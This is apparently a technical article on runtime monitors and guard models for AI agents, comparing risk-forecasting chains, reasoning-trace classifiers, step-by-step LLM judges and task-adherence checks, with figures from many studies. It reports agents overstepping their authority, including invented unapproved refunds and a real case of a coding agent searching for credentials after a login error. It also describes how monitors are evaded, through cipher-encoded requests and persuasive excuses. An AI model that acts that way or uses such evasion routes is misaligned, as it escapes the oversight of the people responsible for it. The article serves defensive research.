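Let *r* be the chance of ever reaching an unapproved refund from Reading, and *d* the chance from Drafting. Each equals the chance of going there immediately plus the chance of going there later by way of another state:

*r* = 0.50*r* + 0.48*d* + 0.02

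*d* = 0.09*r* + 0.01

The equation for Reading simplifies to *r* = 0.96*d* + 0.04. Substituting this into the equation for Drafting gives *d* = 0.0136 / 0.9136, or about 1.5%, so *r* is about 5.4%. The risk from Reading is more than twice the 2% risk at the next step because an agent that stays in Reading or returns to it faces that 2% risk again.

A monitor that stepped in whenever the risk exceeded 5% would stop every run in Reading, the starting state, even though about 95% of runs would have ended properly.

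### How the choice of states changes the answer

The shop could get a more useful estimate by splitting Reading according to the customer's question. Suppose the probabilities for Reading came from 1,000 recorded steps, of which 200 concerned late orders:

| Steps in Reading | Stayed | Went to Drafting | Unapproved refund | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late order | 100 | 81 | 19 | 200 |
| Other question | 400 | 399 | 1 | 800 |
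| All | 500 | 480 | 20 | 1,000 |

If Drafting works as before for both kinds of question, the chance that the agent eventually goes from Reading to an unapproved refund is about 21% for late orders and 1.4% for the rest. With the same 5% limit, the monitor would now step in only on late orders, even though only the description of the agent and its past runs has changed.

Finer states need more data. The estimate for other questions depends partly on a single refund in 800 steps, and with fewer runs there might have been none. ProbGuard can deal with this by adding one to the count of every possible move. If an agent left a state 30 times without entering the prohibited state, and three moves were possible, the estimated chance of the prohibited move is 1/33, or 3%, instead of zero. Thirty steps are too few to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

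Leaving out a state can change the answer even more. If the shop's chain had no Finished state, and the shop rescaled the other probabilities from Drafting to add up to 1, the chance of eventually reaching an unapproved refund would be 100% from both Reading and Drafting, because the agent would keep going until it reached one.

The states in Dhodapkar and Pishori's chain are five risk levels, from safe to violated. The level depends on the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its latest action can be undone. Because the chain has no state for finishing the task, every agent in this model eventually commits a violation. The researchers note that real agents do stop, so they use the chance of a violation within five steps. For the shop's original chain, the chance of an unapproved refund within two steps of Reading is 0.02 + 0.50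 × 0.02 + 0.48 × 0.01, or about 3.5%.

Their data also show that a chain covering different kinds of work can rank risk levels in the wrong order. They ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet 357 times on 40 simulated office and technical tasks. With one chain for all tasks, an agent at the "mild" risk level had a 46% chance of a violation within five steps, compared with 30% at the "critical" level. The "mild" figure was higher because "mild" states came up mostly in communication tasks, where every run ended in a violation. With a separate chain for each kind of task, the chance from "mild" was 85% in communication tasks, and the chance from any level was under 5% in system administration and debugging.

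A monitor with these separate chains flagged 36 of 38 violating runs (94.7%) and 4 of 34 safe ones (11.8%). An LLM judge that saw only the current action flagged 52.6% of the violating runs and 38.2% of the safe ones. But the type of task could explain most of the monitor's success. In the full set of runs, all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs counted as violations, compared with 6 of the other 157. A monitor that flagged every communication and data-handling run, based on task type alone, would catch 97% of the violations and flag 12% of the safe runs.

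The labels may also overstate the danger of communication tasks. They came mostly from rules about which tools the agent had used, and these rules couldn't account for the content of an email. An agent that read customer records and then emailed a properly anonymised summary could still count as having leaked data.

An agent's next step may depend on more than its current state. An agent that is drafting for the first time may behave differently from one that has already gone back to reread the rules. Dhodapkar and Pishori found that also considering the previous state raised the accuracy of next-state predictions from 75% to 82%, but did not change how many violations their monitor caught or how many false alarms it raised.

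### ProbGuard's results

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard on a simulated household agent that ran on GPT-4o mini, building a chain from 30 runs of each task. They express their thresholds as the lowest acceptable chance of staying safe, which the table converts into the highest acceptable risk:

| Response to a warning | Highest acceptable risk | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
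| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the run | 70% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the run | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the run | 30% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the run | 10% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the model and let it plan again | 10% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping runs early prevented nearly all the unsafe outcomes, but the agent then completed only about one task in ten. A warning was a much better compromise. It added the broken rule and the estimated danger to the model's prompt, and the agent could often find another way to do the task, but about one run in seven was still unsafe. A warning alone would be a poor choice for an unapproved refund, because the shop can hold the payment instead.

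The researchers also applied ProbGuard to a driving simulator running Apollo, driving software that combines neural networks with hand-written control logic and does not use a language model. ProbGuard warned of every traffic violation or collision in seven scenarios, up to 38.66 seconds ahead. The longest warning required a risk limit of 30%, and at that limit ProbGuard also flagged every safe drive. At a limit of 70% it flagged no safe drives, but the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, and the shortest of these is too short to be useful.

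Thirty runs are also far fewer than the researchers' own analysis requires. They would have needed between 185 and 1,016 runs to be 95% confident that the estimated risk in the driving tests was within 10 percentage points of the true risk. That guarantee would still assume that the states were well chosen. More runs won't correct a chain that leaves out something that affects the danger.

### DreamGuard

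*DreamGuard* replaces hand-picked states with ones that a neural network learns. Before each action, a fixed language model turns the task, the latest observation and the proposed action into embeddings of 2,560 numbers. A smaller network keeps a summary of the run so far and predicts what that summary will be after the action. It computes two scores from this prediction, one for the danger of the action itself and one for danger that is building up.

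DreamGuard learns to score rising danger from the steps before a hazardous action. The training target is 1 for the hazardous action and the step just before it, about 0.51 two steps before, 0.26 three steps before, and zero for earlier steps. DreamGuard keeps two running averages of this score and combines them with the score for the action, so several weak signs can add up to a warning. For example, if all three had full weight, values of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 would combine to 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.55. The whole check takes about 25 milliseconds.

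DreamGuard sets its thresholds using safe runs. It takes the highest score from each run, sorts these scores, and chooses a threshold that only a target share of them exceed. With 99 safe runs and a target of 5%, the threshold would be the 95th-lowest score. About 5% of future safe runs should then raise an alarm, if they resemble the earlier ones.

They trained DreamGuard and set its thresholds on runs from *SafetyDrift*, then tested it on other runs from the same source and on three unrelated test sets:

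| Test set | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

DreamGuard reports intervening before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe long runs on the SafetyDrift test set, by an average of 3.63 steps. On ASSE-Security, it did so in only 34.8% of unsafe runs, compared with 48.4% for TRACES, though TRACES also flagged 36.1% of the safe runs. DreamGuard's lower rate on ASSE-Security is partly due to the test set, where many attacks arrive in a single step, so there may be nothing to notice beforehand.

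The SafetyDrift test was probably small. All seven guardrails' detection and false alarm rates are consistent with a test of 27 unsafe runs and 27 safe ones, in which case 96.3% would be 26 out of 27. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be between about 82% and 99%. DreamGuard also takes the task instruction as input, so it could have learned that messaging tasks in this data usually end in a violation.

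Some actions labeled hazardous may also have been harmless. In one of DreamGuard's published examples, an agent has to update software that has a known flaw. It reads the list of installed packages and a report on the flaw, searches the code, and then requests a page from the public index of Python packages. The dataset labels this last request as the hazardous action, although looking up a package there is a normal part of the job. DreamGuard let the seven earlier steps pass and put the request on hold, so even by the dataset's own label it gave no advance warning in this run.

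The developers also ran DreamGuard live alongside an agent based on GPT-5.1, on 100 cases drawn from ASSE-Security with simulated tools. Of the 48 unsafe cases, 35 ended safely with DreamGuard, 32 with TS-Guard, the next best system, and 9 with no guardrail. The agent completed 47 of the 52 harmless tasks with either guardrail and 49 with none.

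## Judging the reasoning text step by step

In run A, the agent misreads the approval rule in its reasoning before it requests the refund, so a monitor that judges the reasoning text could act before there is a payment to block. A guard model can classify a finished trace as safe or unsafe, usually by looking for hazardous content. An LLM judge can read each step as it appears and look for the first mistake, which suits the inference definition.

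### Guard models on reasoning traces

Most guard models were trained on prompts and replies, and they do worse on reasoning traces. In a pilot study, *ReasoningShield* compared six moderation tools on answers and traces from Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. Every tool had a lower F1 score on the traces than on the answers for all three models. On Grok 3's output, Llama Guard 4 fell from 44.7% on answers to 29.3% on traces, and the original Llama Guard fell from 42.1% to 6.9%.

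One likely reason the tools did badly is the length of the traces. A trace can run to thousands of tokens, change direction several times and reach a safe conclusion after harmful content in the middle. But the tools also did badly on Claude's shortest traces, those of up to 128 tokens, where they caught only 4% to 36% of the unsafe ones. Some of Claude's traces presented harmful material as medical or workplace safety education.

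Wu and colleagues ran a larger comparison with *TRACE*, using 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. The safe prompts came from real conversations, and the unsafe ones from a collection that disguises harmful requests with ten kinds of attack. Four small reasoning models responded to the prompts. Three larger models then labelled each prompt, trace and response as safe or unsafe and quoted evidence for each label. The majority vote decided the final label. The researchers kept a quotation only if it matched the source word for word and came from a model that had voted with the majority. People relabelled any item that had no quotations left.

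This produced 5,000 complete sets of prompt, trace and response out of nearly 8,000 attempts. The others lacked a trace or a response. Output stopped at 6,000 tokens, so in some of the incomplete attempts the model may still have been reasoning at the limit. If so, the test leaves out some of the longest traces.

The table gives F1 scores for four of the 18 guard models. The last row gives the score of a monitor that flags everything, calculated from the share of unsafe items.

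| Guard model | Prompts | Responses | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 88.27% | 86.11% | 84.26% |
| PolyGuard-8B | 91.17% | 84.15% | 82.57% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.37% | 69.86% | 59.63% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 66.52% | 62.92% | 50.73% |
| Average of all 18 | 75.75% | 70.53% | 66.31% |
| Flagging everything | about 73% | about 62% | about 63% |

YuFeng-XGuard-8B, from Alibaba, scored best on responses and reasoning, and PolyGuard-8B scored best on prompts. Fourteen of the 18 models scored highest on prompts, then responses, then reasoning. The gap between prompts and reasoning is partly due to the share of unsafe examples, which tends to raise F1 when it is higher and was 57% for prompts but only 46% for reasoning traces. Responses are a fairer comparison because 45% of them were unsafe, and the average model still scored about four points lower on reasoning than on responses.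 Six of the 18 models scored lower on the traces than they would have by flagging every trace as unsafe.

Nearly half of the traces were unsafe, partly because two of the four reasoning models Wu and colleagues used were copies edited to stop refusing (abliteration). A shop's agent should produce far fewer unsafe traces. YuFeng-XGuard-8B caught 86.35% of the unsafe traces and wrongly flagged 15.77% of the safe ones. At those rates, if 1% of the shop's 10,000 daily traces were unsafe, the guardrail would flag 86 of them correctly and about 1,560 safe traces by mistake. There would probably be fewer false flags in practice, because traces about late parcels should be easier to clear than safe traces written in response to an attack.

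Even the best guard models performed poorly on one of the attacks. It encodes the harmful request, for example with a simple letter-substitution cipher, and tells the target model to decode it and answer. On the resulting traces, F1 fell to 38.85% for YuFeng-XGuard-8B and 15.25% for PolyGuard-8B.

### Training a guard model on traces

*ReasoningShield* trains two small guard models, with one and three billion parameters, on 7,000 reasoning traces. Three general models labelled the traces, and people settled the cases with no majority. The labelling models agreed on about 4,000 traces, and the guard models learned to write a matching analysis and verdict for each. On the other 3,000, where the labelling models disagreed, the guard models learned to prefer an analysis with the right verdict over one with the wrong verdict.

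On a test set with human labels, the larger guard model had an F1 of 91.8% on traces from open models and 81.4% on traces from commercial ones. The same four open models wrote the training traces, so 81.4% is the better guide to how it would do on an unfamiliar model. Wu and colleagues did not test it on *TRACE*, and the two test sets differ too much to rank it against YuFeng-XGuard-8B.

Training on traces seems to help small models. GuardReasoner, an earlier guard model with the same size and base model as the larger of the new guard models, had similar training but learned from prompts and responses instead of traces. It averaged 80.0% across four groups of traces, compared with 89.6% for the new model. Qwen2.5-72B, a large general model, did not need this training. Given the same instructions as a prompt, it scored 89.0% on the open models' traces and 82.5% on the commercial ones. But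 it needed 135 GB of graphics memory, compared with 2.3 GB for the smaller guard model, so the main benefit of the training may be lower memory use.

Both guard models assign each trace one of three labels. A trace is "harmful" if it gives details someone could act on, and "potentially harmful" if it only hints at a method. By default, both of these labels count as unsafe. The "potentially harmful" label causes most of the errors. The larger guard model labelled 98.9% of harmful traces correctly, but only 81.7% of potentially harmful ones.

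Some of the labels counted as correct are also debatable. In one example that the developers present as a success, a user asks why Americans are hateful towards Mexicans and people from the Middle East. The trace discusses history, economic anxiety and stereotypes. The guard model's analysis describes the trace as nuanced but labels it "potentially harmful" because an account of the causes of prejudice could be misused, a reason that would also apply to a history teacher's notes.

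Run A would pass, because a trace that deals with a harmless request counts as safe under these definitions. The developers say their work doesn't address tool misuse or agents that pursue the wrong goal.

### Finding the unsafe passage

A reviewer who receives a flagged trace of 3,000 words needs to know where to look. Some guard models write an explanation with their verdict, and Wu and colleagues compared these explanations with the evidence that their labelling models had quoted. For each item, the score is:

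overlap = 2 × shared words / (words in the explanation + words in the evidence)

Strictly, the formula counts tokens. YuFeng-XGuard-8B had the highest average overlap on reasoning, at only 14.88%.

That figure probably makes the explanations look worse than they are. Suppose the evidence is a 30-word passage and the guard model describes it accurately in 50 words, six of which also occur in the passage. Counting those six words in both texts, the overlap is 12/80, or 15%. A low score could therefore mean either a good paraphrase or an explanation that points to the wrong passage, and both probably occur. In one published case, a guard model called Octopus correctly labelled a prompt, trace and response as unsafe, but its explanations failed to identify the unsafe content.

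*ReasoningShield* used human reviewers to check the explanations instead. They found that the guard model's analysis identified at least one passage supporting the correct label in 89.2% of 120 risky traces. This measure is more useful for a reviewer, but it is lenient, because one correct passage was enough even if the analysis missed others. The reviewers found no false accusations in 80 safe traces, but those traces may have been easy, since the same guard model mislabelled about 10% of safe traces in another of the paper's tests.

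A guard model's explanation may not be the cause of its verdict, even when the explanation is accurate. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) found that regenerating a guard model's reasoning almost never changed its verdict, and that training a model to give the verdict directly worked as well as training it to reason first. The verdict seems to be fixed before the model writes any reasons. A reviewer can use the explanation to find a suspicious passage, but should then read the passage and judge it independently.

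### Whole traces, windows and single tokens

A builder can also cut a trace into pieces and run an ordinary guard model on each. *ReasoningShield* tested this on 200 traces with 100-token windows, counting a trace as unsafe if the guard model flagged any window. Llama Guard 4's F1 rose from 50.7% to 76.7%, and WildGuard's from 63.9% to 85.3%. The larger ReasoningShield model, which read each trace whole, scored 92.5%.

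Windows help because the guard model doesn't have to find a harmful passage among thousands of harmless words. But a guard model given only one window lacks the earlier context, and false alarms add up over a long trace, as they do with sentence-by-sentence flags. The developers report only F1 for this test, which doesn't show how much the false alarms increased.

If users see the reasoning as the model writes it, judging the whole trace or a late window of it comes too late. Some guard models therefore judge each token as it appears. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) says that in nearly 86% of unsafe replies, the first token its streaming version flagged was in the sentence that people had marked as unsafe. When the replies included reasoning, the report used a looser measure, and the guard model detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases. The report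 attributes the difficulty of judging reasoning to the informal, unstructured way that models reason.

A monitor can also flag a response before it becomes unsafe. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), people marked the first unsafe token in 300 responses. Two streaming guard models, including the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, tended to interrupt before that token, apparently in reaction to keywords. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes such errors to missing later context, which is also why a live monitor has difficulty with the labels of Kakkar and colleagues.

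Judging units larger than a token is a compromise. *SentGuard* (2026) waits for the end of each sentence, on the grounds that single tokens carry too little meaning for a stable verdict and that evidence of unsafe reasoning builds up gradually. The monitor in *Beyond Content Safety* waits for the end of a paragraph.

### A judge that reads each step

In that work, Wang and colleagues prompt a general language model to look for their nine error types while another model reasons. They don't train the judge. The process has five parts:

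1. The monitor watches the reasoning as the model writes it. Each time a blank line appears, it treats the text since the last blank line as one step.
2. It sends the judge the original problem, any background information, all the earlier steps and the new step.
3. The prompt defines the error types and tells the judge to assess only the new step, using the earlier ones as context.
4. The judge returns a verdict in a fixed format.
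5. If the verdict reports an error, the monitor interrupts the model. Otherwise the reasoning continues.

For run A, a correct verdict might look like this:

| Field | Invented verdict |
|---|---|
| Error detected | True |
| Error type | Misinterpretation |
| Confidence | 0.9 |
| Location | "The approval rule is for disputed orders" |
| Explanation | The rule applies to every refund above $50 and makes no exception for undisputed orders |

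The location must be an exact quotation, so software can check that the words occur in the step. The judge could write this verdict only if the shop had included the system prompt in the problem or the background information.

A judge needs the earlier steps to detect some errors. It can't recognise a contradiction without both statements, or a loop without the earlier repetitions.

The prompt exempts guesses and questions, so the judge would let run B continue when the agent asks itself whether the rule covers only disputed orders. In run A, the agent states the same idea as a fact, so the judge can flag it.

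The exemption is riskier for agents than for models that solve maths problems. A guess that affects the answer to a maths problem will usually turn into a claim at some point. An agent could write "Perhaps the rule is only for disputed orders" and then request the refund without ever asserting the guess. The shop could close this gap by sending each proposed tool call to the judge as a step and telling the judge to treat it as a definite conclusion.

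### How often the judge found the first error

Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on 450 reasoning chains that contained errors. A judge scored a point for a chain only if it picked out the exact step where the first error occurred. For comparison, they included a process reward model, which is a model trained to score each step of a mathematical solution. The table shows the overall results and those for four of the error types:

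| Judge | All errors | Misinterpretation | Missing constraints | Logical fallacy | Reasoning loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.11% | 94% | 42% | 100% | 94% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 83.56% | 82% | 50% | 90% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83.56% | 90% | 50% | 94% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 68.67% | 74% | 34% | 68% | 62% |
| Process reward model | 68.00% | 68% | 22% | 82% | 88% |

Wang and colleagues' description of their test set doesn't match their results. They write that they drew 50 chains from each of six datasets, which would make 300. But every score for a single error type is a multiple of 2%, as it would be with 50 chains per type, and the overall scores are the plain averages of the nine types. They probably sampled 50 chains for each error type, 450 in all, and described the sampling wrongly.

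Loops, goal deviations and premature conclusions make up a third of such a test set, but at most 1.7% of the errors that models made on Omni-MATH without an attack. Weighting the scores by how often each error type occurred in Omni-MATH keeps Gemini at about 88% and the process reward model at about 68%, but lowers GPT-4o to about 62%. GPT-4o's unweighted lead over the reward model, which was only three chains, therefore depends on the mix of errors.

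The list of error types helped mainly with the same three types. It raised the share of loops that Gemini located from 2% to 94%, and the share of goal deviations from 30% to 98%. Gemini's average on the other six types rose only from 82% to 83%. A judge told only to look for errors may not count repetition as one, so the result again depends on how errors are defined.

Missing constraints were the hardest type of error for all four judges, which located between 34% and 50% of them. With only 50 chains, a score of 50% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 37% to 63%. The scoring may also be harsh. No sentence contains the omission, so the annotators had to decide at which step the constraint should have appeared, and a judge that flagged it one step later got no credit.

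The weakness matters for the shop. In run A, the agent mentions the approval rule but misreads it, so the error is closest to misinterpretation, where the judges did much better. A labeller could also call it a missing constraint, since the agent drops the rule for undisputed orders. If the agent had paid the $80 without mentioning the rule, the error would clearly be a missing constraint. The shop would lose the same amount, but the judge would have to notice that the reasoning never mentions the rule.

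### False alarms, delay and cost

To measure false alarms, Wang and colleagues ran the monitor on 193 correct solutions to maths problems. With Gemini as the judge, it flagged two (1.04%), which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.7%. The process reward model flagged seven. A simple fact-checking prompt given to GPT-4o flagged 163, so an LLM judge can be useless with the wrong instructions.

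The paper doesn't report a false positive rate for the other three judges, including GPT-4o, which was the judge in the live tests against attacks. In one of these tests, the BadChain attack led DeepSeek-V3.2 to a wrong answer on 78% of questions without the monitor and on none with it. A monitor that interrupted every run would also reduce the figure to zero. Without knowing how many correct solutions GPT-4o interrupted, a reader can't tell how much of the protection came from good judgment.

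The delay measurements have a similar gap, because Wang and colleagues took them only during attacks. BadChain runs on DeepSeek-V3.2 took about 4% longer with the monitor. Attacks that trap a model in a loop ended much sooner. In one case, the run lasted under 4 seconds with the monitor and more than 428 seconds without it. These savings don't apply to ordinary runs, which have no loop to cut short.

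In one failed case, a model repeated itself without ever writing a blank line, so the monitor received the whole loop as a single step. The judge quoted so much of the text that it ran out of space before finishing its verdict. The run took 50 seconds instead of 42. Wang and colleagues suggest cutting steps at a fixed number of tokens.

The monitor runs in parallel with the model, which keeps the delay small but doesn't guarantee a verdict before a tool call starts. In run A, the refund tool started a tenth of a second after the model finished its reasoning, when the judge would almost certainly still have been evaluating it. To guarantee that the verdict came first, the shop would have to hold each tool call until the judge had cleared every step before it.

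Reading all the earlier steps each time also takes a lot of computation, much as storing every model input in full takes a lot of space. For a trace of 40 steps with 100 tokens each, the judge reads 82,000 tokens to check 4,000, and it also reads the instructions 40 times. *PGuard* (2026) reduces the computation for content checks by sending only flagged material to a slower guard model that reasons about it, the same kind of two-stage check that Anthropic's output monitor uses. The shop could similarly call the judge only on traces that mention refunds or lead to a refund request, but the judge would then miss any problem in a trace that this first check didn't select.

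### From maths problems to agents

Most of the evidence for step-by-step judging comes from mathematics. Wang and colleagues leave agents to future work, and there are good reasons to expect lower scores on agents.

A maths problem usually contains everything the judge needs, but an agent's reasoning depends on facts elsewhere, such as whether a manager approved a refund. If the agent writes that the manager did, the statement may be consistent with the earlier steps and still be false. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) notes that a reliable judge may need its own tools to inspect the agent's surroundings, at a much higher cost. It also warns that an LLM judge may apply the same criteria inconsistently. The reasoning text may also leave out the agent's real reasons.

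Guard models for agents already use a wider input. The one in *ToolSafe* (2026) judges a proposed tool call before it is sent, using the user's request, the earlier actions and their results, the tool's description, and the reasoning behind the call. *StepGuard* (2026) separately assesses whether a source of risk is present and whether the step is unsafe. If a product review contains an instruction to issue a refund and the shop's agent ignores it, the risk is present but the step is safe. A monitor that merged the two judgments would penalize the agent for reading the review.

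Early results suggest that general-purpose models do this work poorly. *TrajAD* (2026) created faulty agent runs by altering correct ones, and general-purpose models struggled to tell the two apart. *TrajAD* trained a small model for the task instead. Altered runs may be easier or harder to recognise than natural failures, so a builder would also want labels on unaltered runs. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) supplies human labels for 8,509 actions in 1,000 runs, but these labels rate whether each action was effective, and an effective action may still be unauthorised, such as a refund that satisfies the customer but was never approved.

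Stopping an agent also differs from stopping a calculation because the agent's actions may already have taken effect. TrajAD halts a run when it detects a fault and lets the agent return to the faulty step instead of starting again. This works well for a wrong sum or a misread rule. But if the judge's verdict arrives after the refund call, returning to the misread rule doesn't recover the $80 already paid to the customer.

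## Checking a run against the task the user set

An agent can reason correctly and still do something that nobody asked for or allowed. A task monitor looks for this by comparing the agent's actions with the user's request and the written limits on the agent's authority. A monitor for statistical drift instead compares the run with past runs.

### What the monitor reads

The monitor needs the request in the user's own words, because the agent's summary of it may already contain the mistake. It also needs the system prompt, the permissions and any written approvals from staff, which define what the agent is allowed to do. It needs the arguments of each action as well as the tool name, because a $30 refund and a $300 refund use the same tool.

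Builders disagree about whether to show the monitor the results of earlier tool calls and the agent's reasoning trace. Tool results can confirm that an order exists or that a manager approved a payment, but they can also contain planted instructions aimed at the monitor. The reasoning trace can show why the agent chose an action, but an LLM judge may accept a persuasive excuse in it.

With these inputs, an LLM judge can work in four steps:

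1. State the task in one sentence, using only the user's messages.
2. List what the task and the written authority permit, what needs approval and what is forbidden.
3. Compare each action with the list, asking both whether it helps with the task and whether the agent is allowed to take it.
4. If an action fails, cite the first step that departs and the words in the request or rule that it departs from.

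The judge should finish the list before it receives the agent's actions, or it may broaden the list to fit them. The citation lets a reviewer check the verdict without rereading the whole run.

### Run A and a necessary detour

In run F, another invented case, a customer asks where her parcel is and gives an order number. The lookup finds nothing. The agent searches her account, finds an order whose number has two digits swapped, reads the warehouse's dispatch log, and tells her that the parcel leaves tomorrow.

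| Step | Run A | Run F |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Explain why the order is late | Tell the customer where her parcel is |
| Permitted | Reading the order and carrier records | Reading her account, her orders and the warehouse log |
| Needs approval | Refunds above $50 | Refunds above $50 |
| Comparison | The lookup helps and is permitted. The $80 refund answers no request and has no approval. | The request mentions neither the account nor the log, but both help to find the parcel and both are permitted. |
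| Verdict | Departs at the refund call, against the $50 rule | No departure |

A helpful detour can still exceed the agent's authority. Suppose the agent in run F had no access to customer accounts and logged in with a staff password it found in a note. The search would still help the customer, but nobody gave the agent permission to use that password. Anthropic reports in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that, after a login error, one of its coding agents began searching for other credentials without asking.

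*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) defines an aligned action as one that serves the user's instruction and nobody else's, has no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and plausibly contributes to the task, directly or indirectly. An action can meet this definition even if it is slow, exploratory or unsuccessful.

The researchers applied this definition to agents that operate a computer through its screen. People labelled 2,264 steps from 558 runs and marked 1,000 of those steps as misaligned. The table compares three monitors that all used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The last column is calculated from the precision and recall that the researchers report.

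| Monitor | How it judges an action | Misaligned steps flagged | Aligned steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Shield | Compares it with each separate instruction in the request | 75.8% | About 41% |
| InferAct | Infers a task from the agent's behaviour and compares that with the request | 96.0% | About 81% |
| DeAction | Clears obvious steps quickly and analyses the rest in detail | 74.0% | About 8% |

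InferAct caught nearly every misaligned step, but it also flagged four in five of the proper ones, so an agent could hardly work with it in place. A check based on how closely each step matches the request will tend to reject indirect steps toward the task.

Ning and colleagues built DeAction themselves and had to adapt the other two monitors to this kind of agent. They also created some of the misaligned steps by inserting an unrelated subtask into a normal run, and such steps may be easier to spot than mistakes the agent makes on its own.

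### AlignmentCheck

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) presents Meta's open-source guardrails for agents, including a task monitor called AlignmentCheck. AlignmentCheck mainly targets prompt injection, in which text planted on a web page or in a tool result redirects the agent.

Each time the agent chooses an action, an LLM judge receives the user's request, the agent's earlier reasoning and actions, and the new action. It does not receive tool results directly, which makes it harder for text planted in them to influence the judge. The developers gave the judge a prompt with a few worked examples instead of training it for this purpose. They instructed it to flag an action only if it is clearly unrelated to the request.

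In one published example, a user asks an agent to visit two people's websites and send them feedback. The judge passes the visit to the first site in about 0.9 seconds. The agent then opens a third site that the request does not mention, and the judge flags it in about 1.5 seconds. But the agent's actions could have looked the same if the first site had moved to a new address. A judge that can't read the page would have to rely on the agent's explanation to distinguish the two cases, and this agent gave none.

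Meta's own test of AlignmentCheck had 600 scenarios, half of which included an attack. With Llama 4 Maverick as the judge, AlignmentCheck caught over 83% of the hijacked agents and flagged 2.5% of the harmless cases. Smaller judges flagged far more harmless cases.

The developers also replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public set of 97 tasks paired with planted instructions:

| Guardrail | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
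|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| AlignmentCheck and a filter for known attack phrases | 1.8% | 42.7% |

A completed task counted as a failure if AlignmentCheck flagged it, so the fall from 47.7% to 43.1% means it flagged about 10% of the successful ordinary runs. That is four times the rate in Meta's own test. One likely reason is that it judged every step of these runs, and a single flag made the whole run count as a failure.

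Every unsafe case in both tests was an attack, so neither shows how well AlignmentCheck would handle run A, where the agent misreads a rule without being attacked. It would probably miss the refund, because the judge's standard inputs don't include the system prompt and a refund is somewhat related to a late order, which makes the case at least doubtful. The shop would have to add the $50 rule to the judge's prompt, ideally with an example of an unapproved refund.

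### Microsoft's task-adherence guardrail

Microsoft offers a similar check called Task Adherence. *Keeping Agents on Track* (2025), a company blog post by katelynrothney, introduced it as a way to prevent "task drift", or departure from the assigned task. Microsoft (2026) still listed it as a preview in April.

The application sends the service a description of each tool and the messages between the user, the agent and the tools, including the planned tool call. The service returns true or false and, if it detects a risk, a reason. The developer decides whether the application blocks the call or sends it to a person.

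In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks how much mobile data they have used, and the agent plans to change their subscription. In Run A, the customer also asks a question and the agent changes something, so Task Adherence might flag the refund. However, if the customer had asked for $80, the refund would match the request. Task Adherence's message format has roles for the user, the agent and tools, but none for a system prompt, so the shop could try putting the $50 rule in the refund tool's description, or leave approval to a written rule.

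The documentation gives no detection or false alarm rates, so a builder has to measure them. Microsoft has tested the feature on English text, and the service returns an error if the input exceeds 100,000 characters. A coding agent can exceed that limit in a long session.

### Vague requests

Microsoft's examples also include a user who says "Write an email to the client about the missed deadline." The agent writes the email and plans to send it. Task Adherence flags the plan because the user asked only for the text. The flag delays the user by a few seconds if they did want the email sent, but without it, a user who wanted to read the email first couldn't take it back.

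She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, treat acting on a vague request as a separate kind of failure. For each action that would change something outside the agent, their monitor, ProvenanceGuard, checks whether the tool suits the task, and then whether the arguments follow from the request or from earlier results. For example, if a user owes two months' rent at $850 a month, a payment of $1,700 passes. Text that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email, is exempt.

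Finally, ProvenanceGuard asks whether the agent had only one reasonable choice. An action *a* passes if:

the context supports *a* AND the context supports no different action *b*

For this check, the judge does not see the agent's proposed action, so it can't invent a justification for that action. If a customer writes "Please sort out my late order," the agent could contact the carrier, send a replacement or request a refund. The request supports all three, so the agent should ask the customer which one they want.

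She and colleagues compared ProvenanceGuard with a plain LLM judge, averaging over 11 language models:

| Test | Plain judge | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of 148 misaligned runs, mostly with vague requests | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Missed, of 62 misaligned runs on office tasks | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Stopped, of 326 successful runs on office tasks | 31.2% | 13.0% |

Some of the stops in the last row may have been right, because guessing can justify a stop even when the guess is correct. The researchers could measure false alarms directly on only 34 runs, which people had labelled as aligned. They found no significant increase in false alarms on those runs, but a sample that small could easily hide one.

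ProvenanceGuard needs the agent's plan for each action. The recorded runs contained no plans, so GPT-5 wrote them after seeing the actions. A real agent's plan may be vaguer, or may not match what the agent does, so ProvenanceGuard may work less well in use.

### Judging consent without the agent's reasons

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve each command or file change. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic found that they stopped paying close attention. Anthropic built auto mode, in which an LLM judge decides whether to allow actions that could do real damage.

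The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the judge to approve something. It also removes tool results, which might contain planted text. In its tests, including this material made the judge worse at catching overeager actions, meaning attempts to help that go beyond what the user authorised.

If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to delete a job with a particular number, a judge that doesn't see earlier results can't tell whether the agent looked up that number or made it up. ProvenanceGuard reads those results and could trace the number.

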